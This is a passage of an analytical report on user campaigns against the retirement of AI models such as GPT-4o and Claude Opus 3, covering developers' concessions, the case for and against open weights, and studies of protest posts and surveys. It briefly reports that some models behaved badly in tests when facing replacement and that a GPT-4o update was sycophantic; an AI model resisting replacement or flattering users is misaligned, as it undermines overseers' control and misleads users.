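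This Gemini user treated GPT-4o's defenders as allies with the same grievance against developers, though one would expect a faction to treat users of a rival company's model as opponents. One post cannot establish a pattern, but it suggests that a dispute over retirement may unite users of different systems as easily as it divides them.

### What Anthropic conceded, and why

On 4 November 2025, three months after the GPT-5 backlash and the Sonnet funeral, Anthropic promised to preserve model weights for the company's lifetime and to interview each model before retiring it. In the interviews, staff ask the model about its development and use and record any preferences it has about future models. They store the answers with the weights and the company's own analysis. Anthropic did not promise to act on the preferences.

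Anthropic listed four downsides to retiring models. Some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users value a particular model, researchers lose the chance to study old models, and, "most speculatively", the models themselves might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value a specific model. Anthropic says it published a help page for people moving between models partly in response to this request.

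Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic explained its continued access by calling the model particularly interesting to study and "beloved by many users" inside and outside the company. It also described Opus 3 as playful, sensitive and prone to philosophical monologues. The blog came about because Opus 3 expressed an interest, in its interview, in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users, and staff suggested a newsletter. They planned weekly essays for at least three months, which they would review and post but not edit. Anthropic warned that a model's answers in such interviews can depend on the context and on how much it trusts the company.

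Anthropic gave user affection and research value as its reasons for keeping Opus 3 available, and model welfare as the main reason for the blog. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* summarises the company's motives as user demand, safety and uncertainty about the models' moral status. Anthropic did not cite petitions, cancellation threats or other user pressure. Having seen what happened to OpenAI, it may also have wanted to avoid similar trouble, but its statements don't confirm this.

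The phrase "inside and outside" may be important because Opus 3 had admirers among the people who could decide to keep it, whereas an OpenAI employee had publicly hoped that GPT-4o would die soon. A few sympathetic staff may do more for a model than thousands of signatures, but outsiders would struggle to see their influence.

Anthropic's list of retirements shows no exception like the one for Opus 3 among the Claude models retired after it. Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5 from its API on 19 February 2026, Haiku 3 on 20 April, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 15 June, and Opus 4.1 on 5 August. It scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a few customers may keep a model for longer. Haiku 3 came from the same generation as Opus 3, so age does not explain why only Opus 3 stayed available. Anthropic had already said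 that it was not promising similar steps for every model, though it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

Anthropic's voluntary commitments have also become a standard for judging other companies, and they can give those companies' users something specific to demand. In its October history of the GPT-4o campaign, 量子位 suggested that OpenAI learn from Anthropic.

### Four concessions and what they cost

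Developers have four main ways to satisfy people who want to keep a model.

| Concession | What users get | Cost to the developer | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The same access for longer | Computing and staff for a limited time | Yes, and it usually ends by itself |
| Paid access | Use of the model through a subscription or on request | Computing and staff for as long as it lasts, less any fees | Yes |
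| Archived weights | A chance that the model will return | Storage, security and some upkeep | Yes, by breaking the promise, but deleting the last copy is final |
| Open weights | A copy that anyone with suitable hardware can run | Little computing, but loss of control and of a commercial secret | No |

A delay is a small concession for a company, and it often helps the company as much as the users, because users get time to adapt and the developer gets time to improve the successor. In the GPT-4o and voice cases, OpenAI restored the old option, released newer ones, and later pointed out how few people still used the old one. Users who accept a delay may therefore have a weaker case when it ends, unless they also obtain a promise about what must happen before the withdrawal.

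Keeping a model available to paying users costs more than the number of users suggests. A model has to be loaded into the memory of expensive chips before it can answer anyone, and those chips work most efficiently when they handle many requests together. A model with few users may occupy as many chips as one with millions but leave them idle for much of the day, so it costs more per user. This helps explain why Anthropic says costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. One reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post about the commitments asked how OpenAI then managed to offer around a hundred models to developers. Part of the answer may be that a larger company has more spare capacity, but the question is fair, because neither company has published what it costs to keep an old model running.

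Archiving a model is far cheaper. Developers rarely disclose the size of their models, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The company must also protect the file from theft and keep software that can still run it. Another reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested running old models occasionally, and argued that doing so once a month would need little computing, although reinstalling everything a model depends on could be more work.

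An archived model helps users only if someone makes it available again. Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does, so it would not protect users if Anthropic closed, as the company behind Soulmate did. Preserving the weights alone would not bring back a Replika or Soulmate companion, which also included the user's settings and the record of past conversations.

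Under pressure, companies have delayed retirements and offered paid access to models. Anthropic offered an archive under little pressure. Users did not obtain open weights in any of the cases in this section. Elon Musk's company xAI did publish an older commercial model, Grok 2.5, in August 2025, but it was following its own policy rather than responding to users who defended a model against retirement.

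### Why publishing the weights is irreversible

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, every request passes through the developer. If the model turns out to be harmful, the developer can stop serving it, replace it with a corrected version, add a filter, close an abusive account or route risky conversations elsewhere. The April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o's sycophantic update depended on this control.

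If OpenAI had published the weights of that update, the rollback would have changed only ChatGPT. Anyone with a copy could have kept running the sycophantic version, shared it, or trained it further to remove its safeguards. OpenAI could not have seen users' conversations with these copies or interrupted one that was going badly. A licence would not have restored its control either. Some GPT-4o supporters proposed Apache 2.0, which grants a copyright permission that is irrevocable as long as users follow its terms. A stricter licence could forbid certain uses, but OpenAI would have to find violators and sue them.

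Hosting companies would still have some control, since most users would rely on them and governments could order them to drop a dangerous model. But users could then look for a host in another country, and private copies would survive.

Supporters of open weights can reasonably reply that a company knows much more about a model at retirement than at launch, because millions of people have used it. Newer models are usually more capable by then, so releasing the old one adds little to what a criminal could do anyway. This does not answer the complaint in the GPT-4o lawsuits, because a manner that harms vulnerable people remains harmful after more capable models appear. Evidence of such harm can also emerge late. The first family sued about fifteen months after GPT-4o's release.

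Only open weights would protect users against both a developer's change of mind and its bankruptcy. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, even when withdrawal is justified. Researchers who want to study an old model do not need open weights. Anthropic offers access to Opus 3 on request and can still switch the model off.

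## What studies of protest posts found

Researchers have studied the GPT-4o protests mainly by collecting posts about them. Unlike interviews held months later, posts record complaints in users' own words during the dispute. But their writers have chosen to speak and have an audience in mind, so the results depend heavily on where researchers looked and how they sorted the posts.

### What users said they had lost

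Lai used X's search service to collect 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, posted by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and restored it during those days. Two researchers read every post, drew up ten codes and decided which applied to each post. "Companionship attribution", for example, meant that the writer treated the model as a partner rather than a tool. A post could receive several codes or none, and a code counted only if both researchers had assigned it.

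About 13% of the posts (192) showed instrumental dependence and 27% (402) showed relational attachment, with 6.3% (93) showing both. Most posts (59%) received no code. Relational attachment was about twice as common as instrumental dependence, but it appeared in a minority of posts even under a hashtag devoted to keeping the model.

The 13% is a weaker measure of reliance on GPT-4o for work than it seems, because only 55 posts (3.7%) received the code for productivity and task automation. Lai's codebook also lists one-sided emotional bonds under instrumental dependence, but the total of 192 posts must exclude that code, which applied to 325 posts by itself. The other three codes in the group would total about 192, and most of those posts have the code "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected and understood. If Lai counted this way, much of the "instrumental" share is about how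 GPT-4o made people feel.

The two coders agreed on 95% of their decisions, but high agreement is easier to reach when most codes are rare and the usual answer is no. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, averaged about 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lai prefers another statistic, which came to 0.93, because kappa can be misleadingly low for rare codes. The common codes are probably reliable enough for rough comparisons.

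In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Hiroki Naito found emotional attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts and 38% of 76 English ones, after putting each post in one of six categories. The posts were from 8 and 9 August, more than 90% of them from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. English speakers wrote more insults and more criticism of OpenAI's conduct, and about a third of their posts fitted none of the five main categories, often because they were memes or in-jokes.

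Naito explains the gap with a theory from cultural psychology that people in East Asia tend to see themselves as more connected to others than Westerners do. Naito did not measure this, and the Japanese and English speakers who posted in those two days may have differed in many other ways.

The coding also has weaknesses. Naito and an AI model, GPT-5-Thinking, sorted the posts separately, and Naito decided the 27 cases on which they disagreed. The paper reports a kappa of 0.82, but 27 disagreements in 150 posts is 82% raw agreement, so kappa would be nearer 0.7. Ambiguous posts went to the category with the stronger emotional tone, a rule that favours attachment. Even if 14 of the Japanese posts counted as attachment belonged elsewhere, attachment would still account for about 60% of the Japanese posts. The difference between these two sets of posts is probably real, though neither set came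 from a random sample of users.

A sample of #keep4o posts comes from people who have already decided that they want the model back. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) instead covers ChatGPT's main Reddit forum as a whole, with 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. In the week of GPT-5's launch, 27.2% of posts (1,332 of 4,898) made at least one of three kinds of complaint: dislike of the new version, anger about losing both GPT-4o and control over the choice of model, and missing conversations. At least 30.5% of the complaining posts also involved emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for companionship or mental health support.

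That is a large share, since OpenAI's own researchers had classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about companionship or social and emotional matters. But the AI classifier detected no emotional side in up to 70% of the complaining posts. On a general forum, most of the backlash looked like customers objecting to a product.

Complaints also varied between emotional uses. Dai and colleagues found complaints about a recent fall in quality in 6.6% of posts about companionship, 1.0% of posts about therapy and 3.0% of all posts. Someone who wants help with anxiety may accept it from a new model, while someone who values a particular personality will notice when it changes. Of more than 4,000 users who posted about either subject, only 446 posted about both.

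### Lost choice and claims of rights

Lai suspected that the loss of choice had turned private disappointment into public protest, and tested this with lists of words and phrases. Lai used one list to score each post from 0 to 3 for lost choice. A post scored 1 for mentioning a sudden change, 2 for stating explicitly that users could no longer choose, and 3 for using language of coercion, such as "forced". Lai used two other lists to identify claims about rights ("choice", "consent", "democracy") and expressions of grief or attachment ("friend", "soul", "goodbye").

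One post reads, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." Going by the published examples, it scores 3 for lost choice because of the word "forced" and counts as a rights claim because of the word "choices". Nothing in it matches the list for grief. Another user's farewell to "Hugh", their "best AI friend and emotional support cryptid", counts as grief and scores 0 for lost choice.

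Among posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% also made claims about rights, compared with 14.9% of the other posts, a ratio of 1.85 (95% interval 1.28 to 2.68). Grief was also more common in posts that mentioned lost choice (19.3% against 13.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Lai concludes that lost choice led people towards claims about rights and did not simply intensify every kind of protest.

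The result for rights is stronger than the one for grief, but the difference between them is uncertain. The interval for the grief ratio runs from 0.91 to 2.28, so the data are compatible with no link or with a link as strong as the one for rights.

Nearly all of the association with rights claims comes from the 31 posts with coercive language, 16 of which (51.6%) claimed rights. With so few posts, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 68%. Rights claims were no more common among the 41 posts with a score of 2 than among those that scored 0 or 1. Lai reasonably calls this pattern suggestive evidence of a threshold.

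Lai's results also call for caution because Lai formed the hypothesis while reading the same posts later used to test it. Lai says the word lists do not overlap, but "removed without consent" is an example of coercive language and "consent" is an example of rights language, so simple text matching could count one phrase in both categories.

The list for lost choice also missed about 90% of the posts that human readers coded as mentioning it. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the readers saw lost choice in about 45% of all posts, while the list found it in less than 6%. The comparison group therefore contained hundreds of posts about lost choice. That 45% share may be more informative than the association, because it suggests that more people complained about losing a choice than expressed attachment to GPT-4o.

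Lai's explanation is psychological reactance, a theory that the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. When people feel that someone is taking away a freedom, they become motivated to get it back. They may resist the change, look for ways around it or recruit others, and they tend to resist more when the threat is open and deliberate. Reactance could explain why people with no special feeling for GPT-4o joined the protest. If reactance is the cause, a company could avoid some anger by leaving users an option, even one that few take.

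The timing of the posts fits this account, but it also fits an explanation based on attachment. In Wu's longer record, activity under the hashtag rose when OpenAI removed the model, when it confirmed that it was routing messages, and when it announced the retirement. Each event both reduced users' control and threatened their bond with the model. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare attached and unattached users who lost the same choice.

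Users can react badly to a new model even when they haven't been forced to switch. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums and compared the tone before and after each model release. They describe a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery with GPT-5.1, but the share of negative posts rose most, by 16 percentage points, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Users praised R1's engineering but complained about censorship, access and reliability. A wave of angry posts after a release is therefore weak evidence that users were attached to the previous model.

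### What the campaign asked for

Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, leaving out replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. The sample covers the disputes over routing and the final retirement, which both came after the nine days Lai studied. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to interpret. It gave each post at most one main theme, and separately recorded any reasons the post gave for keeping GPT-4o and any demands it made.

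The most common theme was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company (15.3% of posts), followed by experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%) and organising the campaign (10.9%). Another 22.8% of posts fitted no theme.

About 40% of posts gave a reason for keeping the model or objecting to a change. Of these, 36.7% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 30.6% the model's style and the quality of its answers, 29.3% users' rights, 28.2% the lack of an equivalent, and 25.2% wider public values such as accessibility. 11.4% cited practical reliance, meaning personalised help with work, study, creative projects and daily life, or a shared history of working together. This was the least common of the main reasons, as it seems to have been in Lai's sample.

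Forty-eight percent of the posts made a specific demand. The table also shows how often posts with each demand gave one of two reasons.

| Demand | Share of posts with any demand | Also cited trust or a relationship | Also cited users' rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and accountability from OpenAI | 46.3% | 8.9% | 37.9% |
| Continued or restored access | 42.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| An end to routing and other changes in behaviour | 20.9% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
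| User control over the choice of model | 19.8% | 10.7% | 50.4% |
| An end to stigma against users | 12.9% | 38.1% | 15.6% |
| Rights and welfare of people or AI | 12.2% | 41.0% | 22.3% |
| Fair notice and adequate replacements | 11.6% | 7.4% | 43.9% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1.1% | 3.2% | 50.8% |

Posts demanding accountability or control often appealed to users' rights and seldom mentioned a bond with the model. Posts asking for respect more often mentioned the bond, and demands for access cited rights and bonds equally. This pattern resembles Lai's separation of rights claims from grief, and it comes from a far larger sample and a different method.

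More posts demanded accountability than access, and more made only demands other than access (15,947) than asked only for access (5,132). Wu takes this to mean that a dispute about one model had become a dispute about how companies manage models in general. But the figures partly reflect a coding rule that a hashtag alone could not count as a demand. A post that accused OpenAI of ignoring its customers and ended with #keep4o would count as a demand for accountability but not for access, although its writer presumably wanted GPT-4o back. A safer reading is that people who wanted the model back also had grievances that its return would not have settled.

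Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, by comparing how five AI models and one person coded 200 posts. For the six main reasons, agreement between the person and the majority of the models was moderate to good (kappa 0.52 to 0.80). Wu has not yet run the same checks on themes or demands, so the order of the first two rows in the table could change, but a gap as large as the one between access and compensation is unlikely to disappear.

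### Staying, leaving and moving a companion

Only 2.32% of the posts in Wu's sample were mainly about alternatives, such as another company's model. Lai also found few stories of moving elsewhere, and attributes this to many users' belief that their companion could exist only on GPT-4o. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Users who believe this can't keep their companion by switching to another model (exit), so they can only protest (voice).

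Two studies of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, complicate this account. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. It grouped the posts by subject, and 16.7% were about coping with model updates and loss. Some users described grief, and one had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to GPT-4o. Others explained how to carry a companion over to a new model by saving old conversations and writing down how the companion spoke. One user said that a daily ritual with their companion had brought the couple through the change to GPT-5.

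For *Large Language Lovers* (2026), Lee, Bo and colleagues returned to the forum between October and December 2025. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments, surveyed 43 people in relationships with AI companions and interviewed 13. The forum's tone had been improving slowly before GPT-5's release and worsened slowly afterwards, with only a small change at the release itself. Updates disrupted relationships but rarely ended them. Some participants moved their companions to other companies' models and had come to see each companion as a set of traits that did not depend on one platform. A few preferred GPT-5, including one who was glad that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

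These findings contradict Lai's less than they seem to. Someone who has moved a companion to Claude has less reason to post #keep4o, so a sample built on the hashtag will contain few such people. Users post under the hashtag to persuade OpenAI that nothing can replace GPT-4o, and reporting a successful move would weaken that case, while on the companion forum the same report is useful advice. Users may also have needed time to learn how to move their companions, and Lai's sample ends a week after the model's first removal.

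The forum studies have limits. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could retrieve only highly ranked posts, which favours experiences that members liked. They used one AI model to label the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with a second model's. Lee and colleagues kept 43 of 502 survey responses after removing spam and poor-quality answers, and they do not present the survey as representative.

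### Whom the posts opposed

Most of the anger in these studies was directed at OpenAI, although the main mark of a faction is conflict with other people. Almost half of the 598 replies in Lai's sample went to Sam Altman or the company's account. One user asked others not to take their anger out on the successor model: "We all love the 4o, but please don't hate the 5."

Some users did see other people as opponents. In Wu's study, about one in eight posts that made a demand objected to how people portrayed GPT-4o's users, for example as addicted or deluded. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 11.4% of posts argued for wider acceptance of AI companionship, and some answered outsiders who harassed members. Such conflict could help hold a group together. But the members were defending themselves and a way of living, and they had companions on several companies' models,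 so a critic of AI relationships would be an opponent for all of them.

The studies are poor tests of hostility towards rival systems. Wu had no separate category for it, and Lai's ten codes describe how people related to the model rather than to one another. The Reddit forum bans political discussion and debate about whether AI is conscious, so its posts cannot show how political its members are elsewhere.

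### Attachment and the time available to regulators

*The GPT-4o Shock* draws the broadest political conclusion of these studies. It argues that people who see a model as a companion will experience an update or a safety restriction as a loss, and that their resistance makes the change harder for a company or a government. The period when the model is easy to change therefore ends as attachment spreads. Naito recommends measuring attachment early, using signals such as sustained daily use and repeated returns after a retirement notice. Naito also recommends that developers introduce changes gradually, with a short overlap between the old and new models.

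In support, Naito compares four cases. Users had little attachment to the older versions when the image generator Stable Diffusion added safety filters and when GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3.5, and they mostly complained about performance. Users were strongly attached to Replika and GPT-4o, and they grieved when Replika was changed and GPT-4o was removed. The pattern is plausible, but Naito assigned the attachment ratings, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of attachment from that of other differences between them.

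The 150 posts provide no direct evidence about regulation, because they are reactions to a company's commercial decision and the study did not examine whether anyone would have accepted the same change for safety reasons or by government order. Later events only partly support the argument, since the first protest won a reprieve but the second failed. Attachment seems to have made the change slower and more expensive without preventing it. A regulator dealing with an urgent danger would still have reason to worry about a six-month delay.

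### Size, motives and later conduct

The number of posts is a poor guide to the number of people. In Lai's sample, ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts and one account wrote 79, while more than half the accounts posted only once. The accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each. One person can also run several accounts. But many people who objected never used the hashtag on X. The main petition for GPT-4o collected nearly four times as many signatures as there were accounts in Wu's study.

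Researchers cannot estimate the share of users who feel attached to a model from the share of posts that express attachment. The share of posts depends on the sample and on what researchers count.

| Study | Posts | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The GPT-4o Shock* | Japanese, first 48 hours | Attachment as the main category | 78% |
| *The GPT-4o Shock* | English, first 48 hours | Attachment as the main category | 38% |
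| Lai | English, #keep4o, nine days | Codes for relational attachment | 27% |
| Wu | 38 languages, #keep4o, eight months | Trust or a relationship as a reason | 15% |
| Dai and colleagues | All of r/ChatGPT, GPT-5's launch week | A complaint that also involved emotional engagement | 8% |

The percentages in the last two rows are shares of all the posts the researchers classified. Wu's figure is 37% among posts that gave a reason, and the figure from Dai and colleagues is at least 30% among posts that complained. Depending on which row they cite, a journalist could accurately report that most or hardly any of the protesters were attached to GPT-4o.

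Motives are even harder to infer. Wu points out that the study recorded the reasons people gave in public, which may not be their only reasons for acting. Lai notes that people may exaggerate grief or anger for an audience. They may also play down their attachment, as the Standard Voice campaign's guidelines advised, and would then look like instrumental users in any of these studies. Appeals to rights may be sincere, but they are also the arguments most likely to persuade a stranger. The agreement between Lai and Wu is therefore good evidence of how the campaign made its case, but weaker evidence of participants' motives.

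None of the studies followed the same people over time to find out what they did next. Wu's sample ends about six weeks after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, too early to tell who adapted, who left and who was still campaigning in the autumn. Lee and colleagues asked people directly how they had responded to updates, but interviewed only 13. OpenAI could compare subscriptions before and after the retirement to see how many people carried out the threat to cancel, but it has not published such a comparison.

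## Surveys and usage figures on how many people are attached

Estimates of how many people are attached to a model have to come from companies' usage data and surveys. Three quantities are easily confused: breadth (how many people are attached), intensity (how much the model matters to each of them) and willingness to act (what they would do or give up to keep it).

### The 0.1% figure

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that "only 0.1% of users" still chose the model each day. It did not give the number of people, and journalists' estimates differed eightfold. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) assumed 100 million daily users and estimated about 100,000 people. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* used an estimate of 800 million weekly users and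 put the number at about 800,000.

The lower estimate is slightly too low. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in late February. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people as active in a week if they sent a message in the previous seven days. Each weekly user was therefore active on at least one of those days, so the daily average must be at least a seventh of the weekly total, or about 129 million. Taking 0.1% of that raises the lower estimate to about 130,000 people choosing GPT-4o each day. The upper limit is about 900,000, if OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users.

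Both limits are numbers of accounts rather than people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. But some users probably chose GPT-4o only on certain days, so more people would have used it over a week than on any one day.

Campaigners fairly objected that the total included free users, who could not select GPT-4o. ChatGPT had just over 50 million consumer subscribers in February, so 130,000 to 900,000 daily users would be about 0.3% to 1.8% of them. The share among subscribers who opened ChatGPT on a given day would be higher. OpenAI's percentage therefore greatly understated GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, although most of them still chose other models.

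The complaints about routing are harder to assess. According to *Save GPT-4o*, ChatGPT kept switching users to versions of GPT-5, and they had to change back by hand. Anyone who didn't notice the switch or didn't bother to change back would have dropped out of the count. *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* describes forced routing, which would have lowered the count only if OpenAI counted which model replied rather than which model users selected. OpenAI did not explain in its notice which it counted.

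Defaults probably mattered more than routing. Altman disclosed in August 2025 that the share of Plus subscribers using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) took the earlier figure as a sign that few people had used the old menu to switch away from GPT-4o. The tendency to stay with the default had kept people on GPT-4o, and it favored GPT-5 once that became the default.

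The 0.1% is thus a rough estimate of the share of users who went out of their way to use GPT-4o. It does not measure how many others would have been happy to have it back as the default.

### Developers' estimates of emotional use

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) comes closer to measuring attachment. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so someone who felt close to ChatGPT but had a full social life would not normally count. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the 0.15% into about 1.2 million people a week.

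Small errors matter a lot at such low rates. OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.15%. The system will also have missed people who never mentioned their attachment. OpenAI called the estimates preliminary and warned that they might change materially.

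OpenAI did not break its ChatGPT estimate down by model, so some of those 1.2 million people may have been attached to GPT-4o, and others to a character they had created or simply to having someone to talk to. The number may also have changed considerably since October 2025. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed a Bloomberg report in December 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users. The same share of that total would be 1.8 million people, but OpenAI has since replaced the models and trained newer ones to discourage exclusive attachment.

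OpenAI's more recent usage data do not establish how many people are attached. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and sorts them by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or "expressing", which means sharing views or feelings without wanting information or action in return. This last category would include a complaint about a bad day at work from someone with no feelings about ChatGPT.

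Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counted conversations rather than users. It used an automated tool to sort about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts, and classed 2.9% as "affective", meaning that the person sought advice about relationships, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay for emotional or psychological reasons. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

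These shares could understate or overstate the number of people involved. One person who talks to Claude every night produces many conversations, while someone who uses it mostly for programming may have one important personal conversation a month. Anthropic did not analyze individual users, which it said made emotional dependency difficult to study. It also trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay, so the results are weak evidence about apps built for companionship. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, but that total does not measure how many were attached to their companions.

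Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations sampled in March and April 2026 sought personal guidance. This is about double the 2025 figure for emotional use, but it covers a different category, which includes any question about what a person should do in their own life. Over a third of these conversations were about careers or personal finance, and only 12% were about relationships. The researchers also filtered the sample for unique users, reducing a million conversations to about 639,000, so heavy users had less influence on the result than in 2025.

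### What population surveys measure

Surveys can cover users of any chatbot, and they generally find much more emotional use than the companies do. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) cites recent American surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. That 4% is over 10 million people, several times the worldwide number OpenAI's estimate implies. The two results can both be true, because a person can use a chatbot for company without neglecting anything or anyone else.

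The results depend heavily on the question. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites nationally representative surveys in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship and 24% said they had used chatbots for mental health. The gap between 4% and 16% is probably due in part to the difference between using AI for companionship now and ever having done so. Asking about frequency better measures habit, and an estimated 8% of British adults use AI for "emotional purposes" every week.

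Surveys of American teenagers vary even more. Two found that 12% and 13% used AI for emotional support. In another, 52% said they regularly used AI for companionship, and in a fourth, 42% said that they or someone they knew had had an AI companion in the past year. The last figure doesn't measure how many teenagers use AI companions, because one teenager with a companion may have dozens of acquaintances who can all truthfully answer yes. The 52% is hard to reconcile with the first two surveys unless many teenagers count casual or playful chat as companionship.

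Regular use is not the same as reliance. *From Reliance to Overreliance* defines emotional reliance as how much people turn to an AI for support and for managing their feelings, and overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or harmful to a person's autonomy. Florence Enock, who led a British survey described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, similarly distinguishes AI that complements other support from AI that replaces important relationships. She says it will take much more research to tell when each happens.

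None of these questions is about a particular model. A person who talks to a chatbot about their anxiety every week may use whichever model the app provides and not notice when it changes. Population surveys therefore suggest how many people could become attached to a model, a much larger group than those who have.

Support for protecting AI is also distinct from attachment to a particular model. In a nationally representative survey in 2023 by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 38% of adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning sentient AI. About one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient. The survey was conducted before GPT-4o's release, and people can favour rights for a hypothetical sentient machine without thinking that any existing model qualifies. People can also want a model back without believing that it is sentient.

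### The movement's survey of 645 people

The most detailed figures on attachment to one model come from the campaign to keep it. Duchesne and Xu (2025) collected responses for their *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* between 4 and 14 December 2025 and prepared the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. Sophie Duchesne is a doctoral student in plant science, and both authors disclosed that they belonged to the Keep4o community and relied on GPT-4o. They recruited through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and kept 645 responses after removing people who failed basic checks.

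Among GPT-4o users who reported a disability or health condition, 65% (236 of 362) said the model was a significant or essential aid. Of 78 autistic users, 90% described it as a "cognitive bridge", although the question had no option for a moderate or slight benefit. About 90% of current users with a condition had looked for a replacement, and 95% of those who had tried said no other model was adequate.

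Respondents had good reason to stress the model's value, because they were told their answers would support advocacy and legal analysis. Recruitment also explains much of the result. Current GPT-4o users made up 421 of the 645 respondents, or 65%, compared with at most a few per cent of ChatGPT's subscribers. Like the samples of hashtag posts, the survey probably missed many people who had found a good replacement. Some evidence for this is that a third to a half of the former users who had left ChatGPT said they had found a suitable alternative.

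Duchesne and Xu also asked people to rate out of ten their wellbeing and functioning before and during their use of GPT-4o. People with conditions reported an average gain of 4.1 points, and those without reported 3.1. Both groups answered during a campaign to keep the model, and were recalling how they had felt months or years earlier. The report wrongly compares the link between reliance on GPT-4o and improvement with the effect of antidepressants. Drug trials assign people to the drug or a placebo at random, while this survey correlated two answers from the same person. Someone who believes that GPT-4o changed their life is likely to rate both their reliance and their improvement highly.

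A second questionnaire went out in February 2026 to disabled respondents who used GPT-4o as an aid, and 110 replied. Three quarters said their relationships with other people had improved while they used the model, and one person said theirs had got worse. This is some evidence against critics' frequent assumption that such use isolates people, but it again relies on memory and on those who chose to reply.

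The campaign later presented the results with fewer qualifications. In its May case file, the #Keep4o Community (2026) reported the finding about relationships as "75% of users". It also wrote that 100% of users who had tried GPT-5.2 said it did not meet their accessibility needs, a figure that comes from 80 people in the follow-up. Under the heading "Therapists Agree", it reported that therapists who had discussed GPT-4o with patients were exclusively positive. This claim came from patients' answers about what their therapists thought, not from therapists themselves.

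Nearly 100 disabled people described GPT-4o as essential to them, which is strong evidence that some users depended on it, even though the sample was recruited from supporters. Respondents also described the kinds of help they valued, which a company could use to improve a successor. The survey does not measure what proportion of GPT-4o's users depended on it, and Duchesne and Xu warn against generalising its results to average ChatGPT users.

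In the questionnaire, 67% of current users chose an open-source release, alone or together with a binding promise of permanent access, as what would meet their long-term needs. Very few of the posts in Wu's sample contained a similar request, so many supporters evidently approve of open weights when offered the option but do not raise the idea themselves.

### Breadth, intensity and action for a single model

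Researchers have at best partial measures of how widely GPT-4o was used and how strongly users were attached to it. OpenAI's 0.1% figure covers the whole service, but it measures how many users chose the model, not how they felt about it. Duchesne and Xu measured intensity by asking respondents how badly they would be affected if they lost the model for good. Among current users, 64% of those with conditions and 49% of the others expected severe or catastrophic harm. People often misjudge how they will react to a loss, and the follow-up could not test these predictions because it closed on 6 February, a week before the retirement.

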